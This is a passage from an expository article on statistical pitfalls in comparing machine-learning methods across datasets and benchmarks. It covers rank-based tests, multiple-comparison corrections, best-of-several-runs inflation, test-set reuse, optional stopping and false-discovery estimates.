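Demšar concluded that outliers or other violations of the t-test's assumptions weaken it on real data, and he recommended the Wilcoxon test. He noted that he had measured rejections, not error rates. The two tests evaluate somewhat different hypotheses, so it is not clear which result is correct.

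Another reason for caution is that much of the Wilcoxon test's advantage in the table may be spurious. Over all 21 pairs of algorithms, the average p-value was 0.07 for the Wilcoxon test and 0.14 for the t-test, and for most pairs the Wilcoxon p-value was close to half the t-test p-value. Comparing one-sided Wilcoxon p-values with two-sided t-test p-values would produce this pattern, and Demšar's critical values for the sign test contain the same kind of error. Even if that happened here, the theoretical case for the Wilcoxon test would remain, since it loses little power when differences are normally distributed and can gain a lot when there are outliers.

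The experiments also measured replicability, the probability that two experiments on the same pair of algorithms both find a difference or both find none. For C4.5 with and without tuned *m*, the Wilcoxon test found a difference in 521 experiments and none in 479, so two experiments would agree only 50% of the time. The t-test had a replicability of 74%, but only because it usually found no difference. Demšar advised using as many suitable datasets as possible.

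### How many datasets a comparison needs

Boulesteix and colleagues turned that advice into a power calculation. For a one-sided t-test, the number of datasets is approximately

J = (t_α + t_β)² × σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the average gain the researcher wants to detect, σ is the standard deviation of the measured difference between datasets, and the t values correspond to the chosen alpha and power. They estimated σ from three published studies that compared classifiers on 6, 7 and 11 cancer datasets, and used values from 3 to 10 points in their calculations. The numbers below are for 80% power and an alpha of 5%.

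| Standard deviation between datasets | Datasets for a 5-point gain | Datasets for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 40 |
| 7.5 points | 16 | 89 |
| 10 points | 27 | 156 |

If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 7.5 points across datasets, a test on five datasets detects an average gain of 5 points about a third of the time, and a test on ten datasets detects it about 60% of the time. Boulesteix and colleagues call studies with the usual 5 to 10 datasets "substantially underpowered".

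They then ran their own comparison on 50 datasets of gene activity, using one simple classifier with different numbers of genes. Selecting 500 genes lowered the error rate by 3.8 points compared with using all of them (p = 0.00005). Selecting only 10 lowered it by 3.6 points, but this difference varied more between datasets, so the p-value was higher (p = 0.009). The difference between 10 and 20 genes was only 0.9 points, but it was highly significant because it was so consistent across datasets. If the estimates for the 500-gene classifier are right, a study with seven datasets would detect its 3.8-point gain only about 40% of the time.

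Researchers have recently studied how many tasks are enough to reproduce the ranking of models from a larger collection. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a ranking based on 15 random tasks from each benchmark had a correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, at an estimated 82% lower cost. With 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.98. These tasks came from the same benchmarks as the full ranking, so the result doesn't show how well the ranking would hold on other benchmarks.

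*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) checked rankings against held-out results. The rank correlation was 0.12 lower with ten random tasks than with the full pool, 0.07 lower with 25 and 0.02 lower with 50. Spreading the ten tasks evenly over subject areas reduced the loss by about 0.04. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) likewise found that deliberately diverse sets of time-series datasets preserved rankings better than random sets.

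These figures do not replace a power calculation. A rank correlation over many models mostly reflects the large gaps between them, and it can be high even if neighbouring models often swap ranks. Datasets chosen for diversity are not a random sample, so the usual standard errors do not strictly apply.

### Effect sizes beside p-values

Neumann, Plastino and colleagues, in *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, compared p-values with effect sizes and power for six classifiers on 50 datasets. Each test covered only one dataset, with 10, 20 or 30 cross-validation folds as its sample. They measured effect size as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, a *d* of at least 0.5 is a medium effect.

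With 10 folds, 8.8% of the t-tests showed no significant difference even though the effect was at least medium. With 30 folds, 9.6% showed a significant difference even though the effect was small. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a p-value alone can be misleading.

The disagreements follow from the definition of *d*, which is the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of folds. With 10 folds, a difference is significant if *d* exceeds 0.72, so every *d* between 0.5 and 0.72 is "medium but not significant". With 30 folds, the threshold is 0.37, so every *d* between 0.37 and 0.5 is "significant but small". The power figures add little information because Neumann and colleagues calculated them from the observed differences.

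The p-values also depend on the number of folds, whose training sets overlap. In one comparison, the p-value fell from 0.10 to 0.002 when Neumann and colleagues divided the same dataset into 30 folds instead of 10.

An effect size in the original units is more informative for a comparison across datasets. In Demšar's example, tuning *m* raised the AUC by 1.6 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.7 points. The interval comes from the t-test and shares its assumptions, but it shows that the average gain could be anywhere from trivial to worthwhile.

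### Verdicts that depend on the other methods

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With *k* methods and N datasets, the statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (sum of the squared average ranks − k(k + 1)²/4).

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. Their average ranks are 3.14 without tuning, 2.00 with *m* tuned, 2.89 with another setting tuned and 1.96 with both tuned. The Friedman statistic is 9.28, so the differences in rank are significant at the 5% level.

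The Friedman test does not identify which methods differ. For that, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test, which requires two average ranks to differ by at least

q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where *q* grows with the number of methods. In the example, the critical difference is 2.57 × √(20/84) = 1.25. The largest gap between average ranks is only 1.18, so the Nemenyi test finds no difference between any two versions, although the Friedman test indicates that there is one.

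With many methods and few datasets, the critical difference is large. For ten methods on five datasets, it is 6.1 ranks, when the largest possible gap is 9. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying brain activity measured with infrared light, has ten baseline models and 23 tasks. The closest earlier benchmark had five tasks. With 23 tasks, the critical difference for ten models falls to 2.8 ranks.

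*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) demonstrates a more serious fault of average ranks with an invented example of 20 datasets.

| Method | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

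Methods A and B are tied, with each beating the other by 30 points on ten datasets, and a test of those two alone gives a p-value of 1. When the researcher includes C, D and E, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4. This happens because the three other methods all fall between A and B on the datasets where B wins, which puts B four ranks ahead, while none of them does on the datasets where A wins, so A is only one rank ahead there.

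Including other methods in a comparison can also make a test miss a real difference between two methods. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, method B was better than method A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three further methods were far better than both. With 20 datasets, the sign test detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time and the average-rank test less than 5% of the time. Including the three strong methods did not change the gap in rank between A and B, but it more than doubled the gap the average-rank test required for significance.

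The problem also occurs with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a refinement called hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, each time including a different pair from five other classifiers. The difference was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs. A researcher could exploit this by adding weak variants of a new method, which would rank between it and its rival wherever the new method wins.

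The remedy is to compare each pair with a test that uses only the results of those two methods. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the two versions of naive Bayes, regardless of which other methods are in the study. The researcher still has to correct for the number of pairs, so whether a difference counts as significant still depends partly on how many methods are compared.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, show that whether two classifiers differ significantly can depend on which others are in the study. They compared time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. When they replaced one classifier with another, two of the remaining classifiers swapped places in the ranking and the difference between them became significant. The Wilcoxon p-value for that pair had not changed,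 but the correction for multiple comparisons compares each p-value with a threshold that depends on the other p-values. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a table of pairwise results that stay the same whichever other methods a study includes.

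## Many comparisons, selective reporting and stopping early

A 5% test limits the risk of a false claim in a single comparison, but most papers make many. This is a good reason to correct for multiple comparisons, even though the corrections can make a verdict on two methods depend on a third. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods on *m* benchmarks and the results are independent.

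1. Each test avoids a false claim with probability 1 − α.
2. All *m* tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m.
3. The probability of at least one false claim is therefore 1 − (1 − α)^m.

If two methods perform equally well, the chance of at least one false claim of a difference in independent tests with an alpha of 5% is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. About half of these false claims favour the old method, but the chance of at least one false win for the new method in 20 tests is still about 40% (1 − 0.975^20).

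The average number of false claims is *m* × α, even if the tests are related. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests of true null hypotheses, which produce three false positives on average. If the results tend to rise and fall together, as when the same two trained models are compared on every benchmark, the false claims cluster, and the chance of at least one is usually lower than the formula for independent tests gives.

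### Three corrections for the same ten p-values

Suppose a comparison on ten benchmarks gives the p-values below, seven of which are under 0.05. The other columns show the thresholds for three common corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
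| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Significant** | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with α/m, where m is the number of tests. The chance of at least one false claim, called the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below α even when the tests are dependent.

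Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the fourth p-value is above its threshold. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. At most m − m₀ false ones come before the first true one, so its threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true null hypotheses gives a p-value that small is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

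The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of claims that are false. The researcher finds the highest rank *i* whose p-value is at most i × α/m and declares every difference up to that rank significant. In the table this is rank 6, so the fifth difference is also declared significant, although its p-value is above its own threshold. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. It applies to the average over many studies, so more than 5% of the claims in any one study may be false.

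All three corrections reduce power. If each comparison has 80% power on its own, applying Bonferroni to ten comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors and lowers the power of each to about 50%. Kotawala calculates that for 40 pairs of models the threshold is 3.23 standard errors and restoring 80% power takes 2.11 times as many questions.

Holm often recovers little of this loss. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted known effects in its data to study bias audits, and Holm flagged almost the same effects as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of what it flagged was real. The choice of correction can determine whether a whole set of findings is significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmarks, using 16 models. One of its new measures correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks,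 both without a correction and under Benjamini–Hochberg, but with none under Holm.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a laboratory that screens many ideas and will retest those that pass. Holm is better for a paper whose readers will treat each claimed win as established.

The researcher must also decide which comparisons to count. Ten models give nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking but 45 between all pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is either 0.0056 or 0.0011. Kotawala makes this choice before looking at the p-values. Comparisons that nobody records are harder to correct for. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, describe how analysts in psychology choose which data to exclude or which outcome to measure after seeing the results, often without realising that this is improper, and find similar flexibility in machine learning. *How to Do Statistical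 Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such choices make the real number of tests much larger than the reported number. It recommends committing to metrics and cut-offs in advance and reporting every configuration tried.

### The best of several equal runs

A researcher who trains a method several times and reports the best run makes a similar mistake, even without a significance test. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected lead of the best run over the method's true average depends only on the number of runs and their standard deviation. The last column of the table compares the best of the new method's *k* runs with a single run of an equally good method. All *k* + 1 runs are equally likely to score highest, so the chance that the new method has the highest score is *k*/(*k* + 1).

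| Runs of the new method | Average lead of the best run | With a standard deviation of 5 points | Chance of beating one run of an equal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 2.8 points | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 91% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 points | 98% |

The gap can be far larger when a few runs do exceptionally well. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model 16 times with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Mao and colleagues deliberately report the best run because they study what training *can* achieve, but the same number would be very misleading as a description of the usual result.

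Checkpoints (saved stages of one training run) and prompts are usually scored on the same questions, so they share some of their random error. If the scores have correlation ρ, the average lead of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For example, if a researcher tries ten prompts on the same 500 questions, every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, and ρ is 0.5, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

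Real prompts differ in quality, so trying several is a sensible way to find a good one. If their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of ten prompts will score about 2.5 points above the average prompt. About 1 point of that is a real difference in accuracy and 1.5 points are luck. Reporting the score used to choose the prompt is a mistake because that score includes the luck.

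Selection can also happen before a model reaches a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The published error margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

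Even if every developer submits only one model, the leader's score is likely to be inflated, because luck helps a model reach first place. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models again and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all the tasks. Scaled to the full number of tasks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They checked the method by choosing a winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. Correcting for the estimated inflation reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

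On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points for the two agents that shared first place with 79.2%. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead exceeds the inflation. This standard is still lenient, because two particular agents at this accuracy must differ by more than about 3.6 points for the gap to be significant on 500 tasks, by Wang's rule of thumb.

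### Testing the winner

An ordinary significance test does not correct for choosing the best of several prompts. A p-value gives the chance of a large gap in one comparison that the researcher fixed in advance, but the best of ten prompts had ten chances to be lucky. If a new model's best prompt out of ten is compared with a single prompt for an equally good old model, a two-sided 5% test finds a significant lead for the new model about 14% of the time, instead of 2.5%. A confidence interval has the same fault because it is centred on the inflated score. If the old model also gets ten prompts, the rate of false leads for the new model drops below 1%, although both scores remain too high.

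A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and testing it once on another. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021), which describes test collections for search engines, recommends the same approach for checkpoints. It suggests dividing the development data into two or three parts, so that researchers can choose a checkpoint on one part and compare network architectures on another.

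The best of ten models trained with different seeds may really be better than the other nine, and fresh test questions would then confirm that. They would not show that the training method is better than its rival, which may have had only one run. To compare the methods, the researcher should give both the same number of runs and compare their average scores.

### Tuning the new method more than the baseline

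Unequal tuning can also create a lead that persists on new test questions. Suppose that two methods are equally good and that the true score of each varies across training settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 50 settings for the new method will lead the best of five for the old one by about 1.1 points on average. The lead is real for those two tuned models, but it exists because more settings were tried for the new method. Testing with more seeds or questions will only make it more statistically significant.

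*Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a paper introduces a method, its comparisons usually favour that method, partly because the researchers know it much better than the competing methods. There is good evidence of this for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. New optimizers are usually compared with AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers after tuning each carefully and found that most of the apparent advantage over AdamW disappeared. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives trained only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

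Some improvements survive fair tuning. The 2026 sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, reports that a newer optimizer, MuonH, kept a speedup of 20% to 30% at the same model size, and that the advantage grew with longer training. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), no other optimizer beat a well-tuned AdamW on two of the four tasks, and the gains on a third were tiny, but two alternatives were clearly better on the fourth.

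Unequal tuning can also hide an improvement. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, and recommends similar tuning budgets for all optimizers. It warns that running a new optimizer with settings that suit AdamW may put it at a disadvantage.

### Reusing one public test set

Researchers sometimes tune on the test set, often because the official test labels are withheld and they have only one labelled set left. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models. They compared eight networks on each of five tasks, trying 30 random hyperparameter settings on each of 30 data splits, and chose the best setting once using validation data and once using test data.

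Choosing on the test data raised average scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language task. A network overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases when only that network had this advantage, but in only 2 of 40 when all networks had it, and in both of those cases the two networks were nearly tied.

The result supports comparing test-tuned scores with each other but not with scores from properly tuned models. Fregonara and colleagues add that the inflation was usually smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That is less reassuring, because averaging many runs reduces the noise but not the inflation. The stable rankings are also averages over 30 data splits, and within a single split, tuning all networks on the test data changed the order of about two of the 28 pairs.

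When a whole field reuses a test set, later models also depend on earlier results, which can in principle make scores meaningless. Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. Someone submits 500 sets of random guesses, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. Each set is now slightly better than chance on these questions, and the majority combines these small advantages to score about 79%, though it would score 50% on new questions. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains that the possible inflation from such an attack grows with √(submissions/questions).

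In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed limiting overfitting to a reused test set by publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Most leaderboards do not do this, yet ordinary reuse seems to have done little harm. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions in which participants could check their progress on one test set, and a second test set, used only once, decided the result. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. When researchers collected new test images for the benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, models scored lower but their rankings stayed almost the same.

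One explanation for this is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the current best, and so behave roughly as the Ladder would require. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that this behavior can fail to protect a benchmark with many criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting of those criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with 2,048 to 32,768 artificial submissions that switched between two existing models. They counted a false winner when a submission ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened in 49% of trials on average when the feedback revealed only new records in the overall score. The rate was 95% when the feedback also revealed a submission's results on separate tasks if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every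 task.

Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development has this effect. The reassuring studies are still the best evidence about normal use, but they mostly cover conventional prediction tasks, often with large test sets. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 points with 50,000 images and 1.8 points with 500 questions, so the same amount of selection can inflate a score about ten times as much on the smaller benchmark.

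Reuse is different from contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that could reproduce complete questions and answers. Scoring those questions as wrong changed the models' ranking.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

A researcher who gets a p-value of 0.08 with five runs per method may train five more of each and test again. Although more data normally makes a comparison more reliable, adding runs only when the first result is not significant raises the rate of false claims. Of 100 comparisons between equal methods, about five end in a false claim at the first test. About three of the other 95 become significant at the second, which brings the total to about 8%.

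The table shows how the error rate grows if the researcher adds equal batches of runs and tests all the data after each one. The last column gives the threshold that would keep the overall rate at 5%. The figures assume normally distributed scores with a known standard deviation, and the rates are similar for t-tests with batches of five.

| Maximum number of tests | False-positive rate at 1.96 standard errors | Threshold for an overall rate of 5% |
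|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

A researcher who keeps testing as data accumulate, with no limit on the number of tests, will eventually find a significant difference between two equally good methods. This happens because the measured gap, in standard errors, keeps fluctuating, and the researcher stops the first time it is large enough, even if more data would have shrunk it again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns of the same problem in AI systems that run experiments in sequence and decide after each one whether to continue.

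### Stopping early at a controlled error rate

Sequential tests account in advance for repeated looks at the data. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) designed one, AdaStop, for reinforcement learning, where small samples were the norm. Among 18 papers from a 2022 conference that used a common set of simulated robots, 11 had only three to five runs.

1. The researcher chooses the batch size N, the maximum number of batches K and alpha. With N = 5, K = 5 and an alpha of 5%, each method gets at most 25 runs.
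2. The researcher trains each method N times and calculates the difference between their total scores.
3. The program carries out a permutation test, exchanging scores between the methods at random within each batch and recalculating the difference each time.
4. It sets a threshold that at most a share α/K of these exchanges exceed, leaving out exchanges that would already have ended the test at an earlier look. Here the share is 1%.
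5. If the real difference exceeds the threshold, the researcher stops and names the method with the higher average as probably better. Otherwise the researcher trains another batch and repeats the calculation with all the data.
6. If no look gives a significant difference after K batches, the test ends without a winner.

The risk of a false claim is at most α/K at each of K looks, so it is at most α in total. In the first batch of five, there are 126 ways to divide the ten scores between the methods, ignoring which method leads. Only one may exceed the threshold, because 1/126 is below the 1% allowed at each look and 2/126 is above it. So the researcher can stop after five runs only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With batches of four, there are 35 divisions, and 1/35 is above 1%, so the researcher cannot stop at the first look.

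When AdaStop compares more than two methods, it first takes the pair with the largest difference and compares that difference with the largest differences that chance produces among all pairs. If the difference is significant, it removes the pair and recalculates the threshold for the rest. This procedure controls the family-wise error rate and, like Holm's method, becomes less strict after each rejection.

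Mathieu and colleagues tried AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues had published. With up to five batches of four runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per method on average. Mathieu and colleagues compare this with 15 runs for the tests in the 2019 guide, which use a fixed number of runs, although such tests of means probably need 15 to 20.

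AdaStop needs fewer runs when a comparison has a clear winner. In another experiment, which allowed up to six batches of five runs per algorithm, it separated SAC from three other algorithms on Half-Cheetah after five runs each. On another simulated robot, it used all 30 runs of both SAC and PPO without finding a difference. Mathieu and colleagues describe SAC and PPO as performing equally there, but a nonsignificant result cannot show that.

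The 5% guarantee applies when two methods have identical score distributions. If only their averages are equal, the false-positive rate can be higher with small samples. In simulations with five batches of five runs, the rate reached 9.5% when one method's scores had two separate peaks, and about 20% when one method did much better in a tenth of its runs. Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum number of runs per method to at least 30.

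AdaStop still requires a maximum fixed in advance, but *anytime-valid* tests do not. One kind works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose a researcher trains two methods in matched pairs of runs and starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half whenever the new method wins and shrinks by half whenever it loses. If each method wins half the time, the stake stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for such tests, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore check the stake after every pair and claim that the new method wins more than half the time as soon as it reaches 20.

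This freedom reduces power. The new method needs at least eight wins in a row to reach 20, while a one-sided sign test with a fixed sample needs only five. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, try to reduce this loss. At each step, their procedure calculates the probability that an ordinary test would reject at its planned sample size if the remaining data followed the null hypothesis, and it stops once that probability is high enough. They report that it keeps nearly all the power of the best possible test and needs substantially fewer observations when there is a real difference.

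## How often published improvements are false, exaggerated or missed

Far more than 5% of published improvements could be false even if every researcher corrected for multiple tests and planned in advance when to stop, because that share depends on the power of the tests and on how many of the tested ideas work, as well as on alpha.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 improve a model and 900 do nothing. Each test has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false claim in the new method's favour.

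1. Of the 900 worthless ideas, 45 give a significant result.
2. Of the 100 useful ideas, 80 do.
3. The researchers announce 125 improvements, of which 45, or 36%, are false.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through the same numbers for candidate drugs. With a power of 30%, there are still 45 false claims but only 30 true ones, so 60% of the announced improvements are false. In general,

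share of claims that are false = (1 − π)α / ((1 − π)α + π × power),

where π is the proportion of tested ideas that work and α is the chance of a false claim for the new method. A two-sided 5% test favours a worthless new method only 2.5% of the time, which lowers the two shares to 22% and 43%.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, writes the formula with odds instead of a proportion. A claim is more likely true than false only if power × odds exceeds alpha. With one useful idea for every nine worthless ones and an alpha of 5%, power must exceed 45%.

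Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the share of results that researchers present as findings when they otherwise would not have been, for instance by choosing another metric. If this happens to 10% of the nonsignificant results in the example with 80% power, there are 130 false claims and 82 true ones, so 61% of the claims are false.

Competition between teams has a similar effect when only the teams that find a gain publish. If ten teams independently test each of the 1,000 ideas, at least one team will find a significant gain for nearly all of the 100 useful ideas and for about 361 of the worthless ones. Someone who saw all ten results for each idea could easily tell the two groups apart, because a useful idea succeeds in about 80% of tests and a worthless one in about 5%.

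### How many ideas work

π is the weakest part of this calculation. The table holds the chance of a false claim for the new method at 5% and varies the other two numbers.

| Ideas that work | False claims at 80% power | False claims at 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 94% |
| 10% | 36% | 60% |
| 25% | 16% | 33% |
| 50% | 6% | 14% |
| 75% | 2% | 5% |

Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, call Colquhoun's 10% "wholly unrealistic", but admit that they do not know the true proportion either. The proportion probably differs a lot between a laboratory that makes small changes to a well-tuned system and one that tries ideas nobody has optimised yet.

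A laboratory that records *every* test could estimate its own proportion. The share of tests that come out significant is π × power + (1 − π) × α, and solving for π gives

π = (share significant − α)/(power − α).

If 125 of 1,000 tests are significant and the power is 80%, then π, the share of ideas that work, is 10%. If the power is really 30%, the same 125 results imply that π is 30%, so the laboratory also needs a decent estimate of its power. Published papers leave out most nonsignificant tests, so they do not allow this calculation.

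The formula above averages over all significant results, including those with very small p-values. A result that only just reaches significance is weaker evidence than this average. Colquhoun's main question, he explains in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015), was how to interpret a single p-value of 0.047. In his simulations with about 80% power, p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 were only 2.8 times as common when there was a real effect as when there was none. If half of all ideas work, 26% of results in this range are false, and if 10% work, 76% are. In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2017), Colquhoun calculates that one would have to be 87% sure of an effect before running the experiment to have only a 5% risk of a false claim at p = 0.05.

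The estimates that include bias are more disputable. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, object that Ioannidis's argument is partly circular, because his model allows even strong studies to provide only modest evidence. In the example, if researchers present 10% of all negative results as positive, even a test with no chance errors leaves 90 false claims beside 100 true ones. The assumed bias produces that result, whatever the data. In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis answers that most findings would probably be false even without bias, except in large or randomised studies. His answer concerns medicine, and it again depends on how many hypotheses are true.

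The problem remains even if no two methods are exactly equal, so that no idea is strictly "worthless". Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, repeated the calculation with true effects that vary continuously, counting an effect as real only if it exceeded half a standard deviation. In a scenario with 80% power, little bias and real effects in half of all experiments, 15% of claims were false in the original model and 24% when the effects followed a single bell curve centred on zero. But many of the "false" claims in the second model concern effects just below the threshold, which have the right direction and may be of some use.

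### Why significant gains are too large

A published improvement can be real but exaggerated. When a comparison has low power, a real gain is significant only if chance inflates the measurement, so the measured gains that pass the test are larger on average than the true gains.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two resulting errors. The exaggeration ratio (type M, for magnitude) is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The wrong-sign rate (type S) is the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign. If the true gain equals one standard error, the power is 17% and the significant estimates average 2.5 times the true gain in size. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example with 500 separate questions for each model, where the standard error is 2.5 points.

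| True lead | Power | Average significant lead | Exaggeration | Significant results for the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5% | 5.8 points | 58 times | 45% |
| 1 point | 7% | 5.9 points | 5.9 times | 13% |
| 2.5 points | 17% | 6.2 points | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 5 points | 52% | 6.9 points | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 7 points | 80% | 7.9 points | 1.1 times | Almost none |

The third column hardly changes, so a reader who sees only significant results will see leads of about 6 to 8 points whether the true lead is 7 points or practically zero. Wrong-sign errors are a serious problem only when power is close to 5%, but significant leads are already considerably exaggerated at 50% power.

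Using few training runs also exaggerates the improvements that reach statistical significance. In Colquhoun's simulations of t-tests with a true difference of one standard deviation, the significant differences averaged 1.14 standard deviations with 16 observations per group, 1.4 with eight and 1.8 with four.

To calculate these errors for a real study, the researcher needs a plausible true effect from outside the study. Observed power uses the study's own inflated estimate instead. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people, which found that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Earlier research on the sex ratio had mostly found differences well below 3 points. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference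 eightfold on average.

In benchmark comparisons, the outside estimate could come from careful re-tests of similar methods rather than from published gains, which selection has already exaggerated.

In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and several colleagues criticise both concepts. They recommend replacing the calculation of wrong-sign errors with a test against a minimum effect, and the exaggeration ratio with the critical effect size, which is the smallest gap that would be significant. In the example the critical gap is 5 points, so a researcher who considers leads above 2 points implausible can see that any significant result must be an exaggeration, without guessing the true lead. This approach is simpler and probably enough for most benchmark papers, but it does not show how often a significant result favours the wrong model, which the wrong-sign rate measures.

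In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Lakens adds that Gelman had described the concepts as mainly rhetorical. In a response published with the post, Gelman said that he regretted the word and still recommends the calculations widely. He rarely needs them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results for significance.

### How often a significant result replicates

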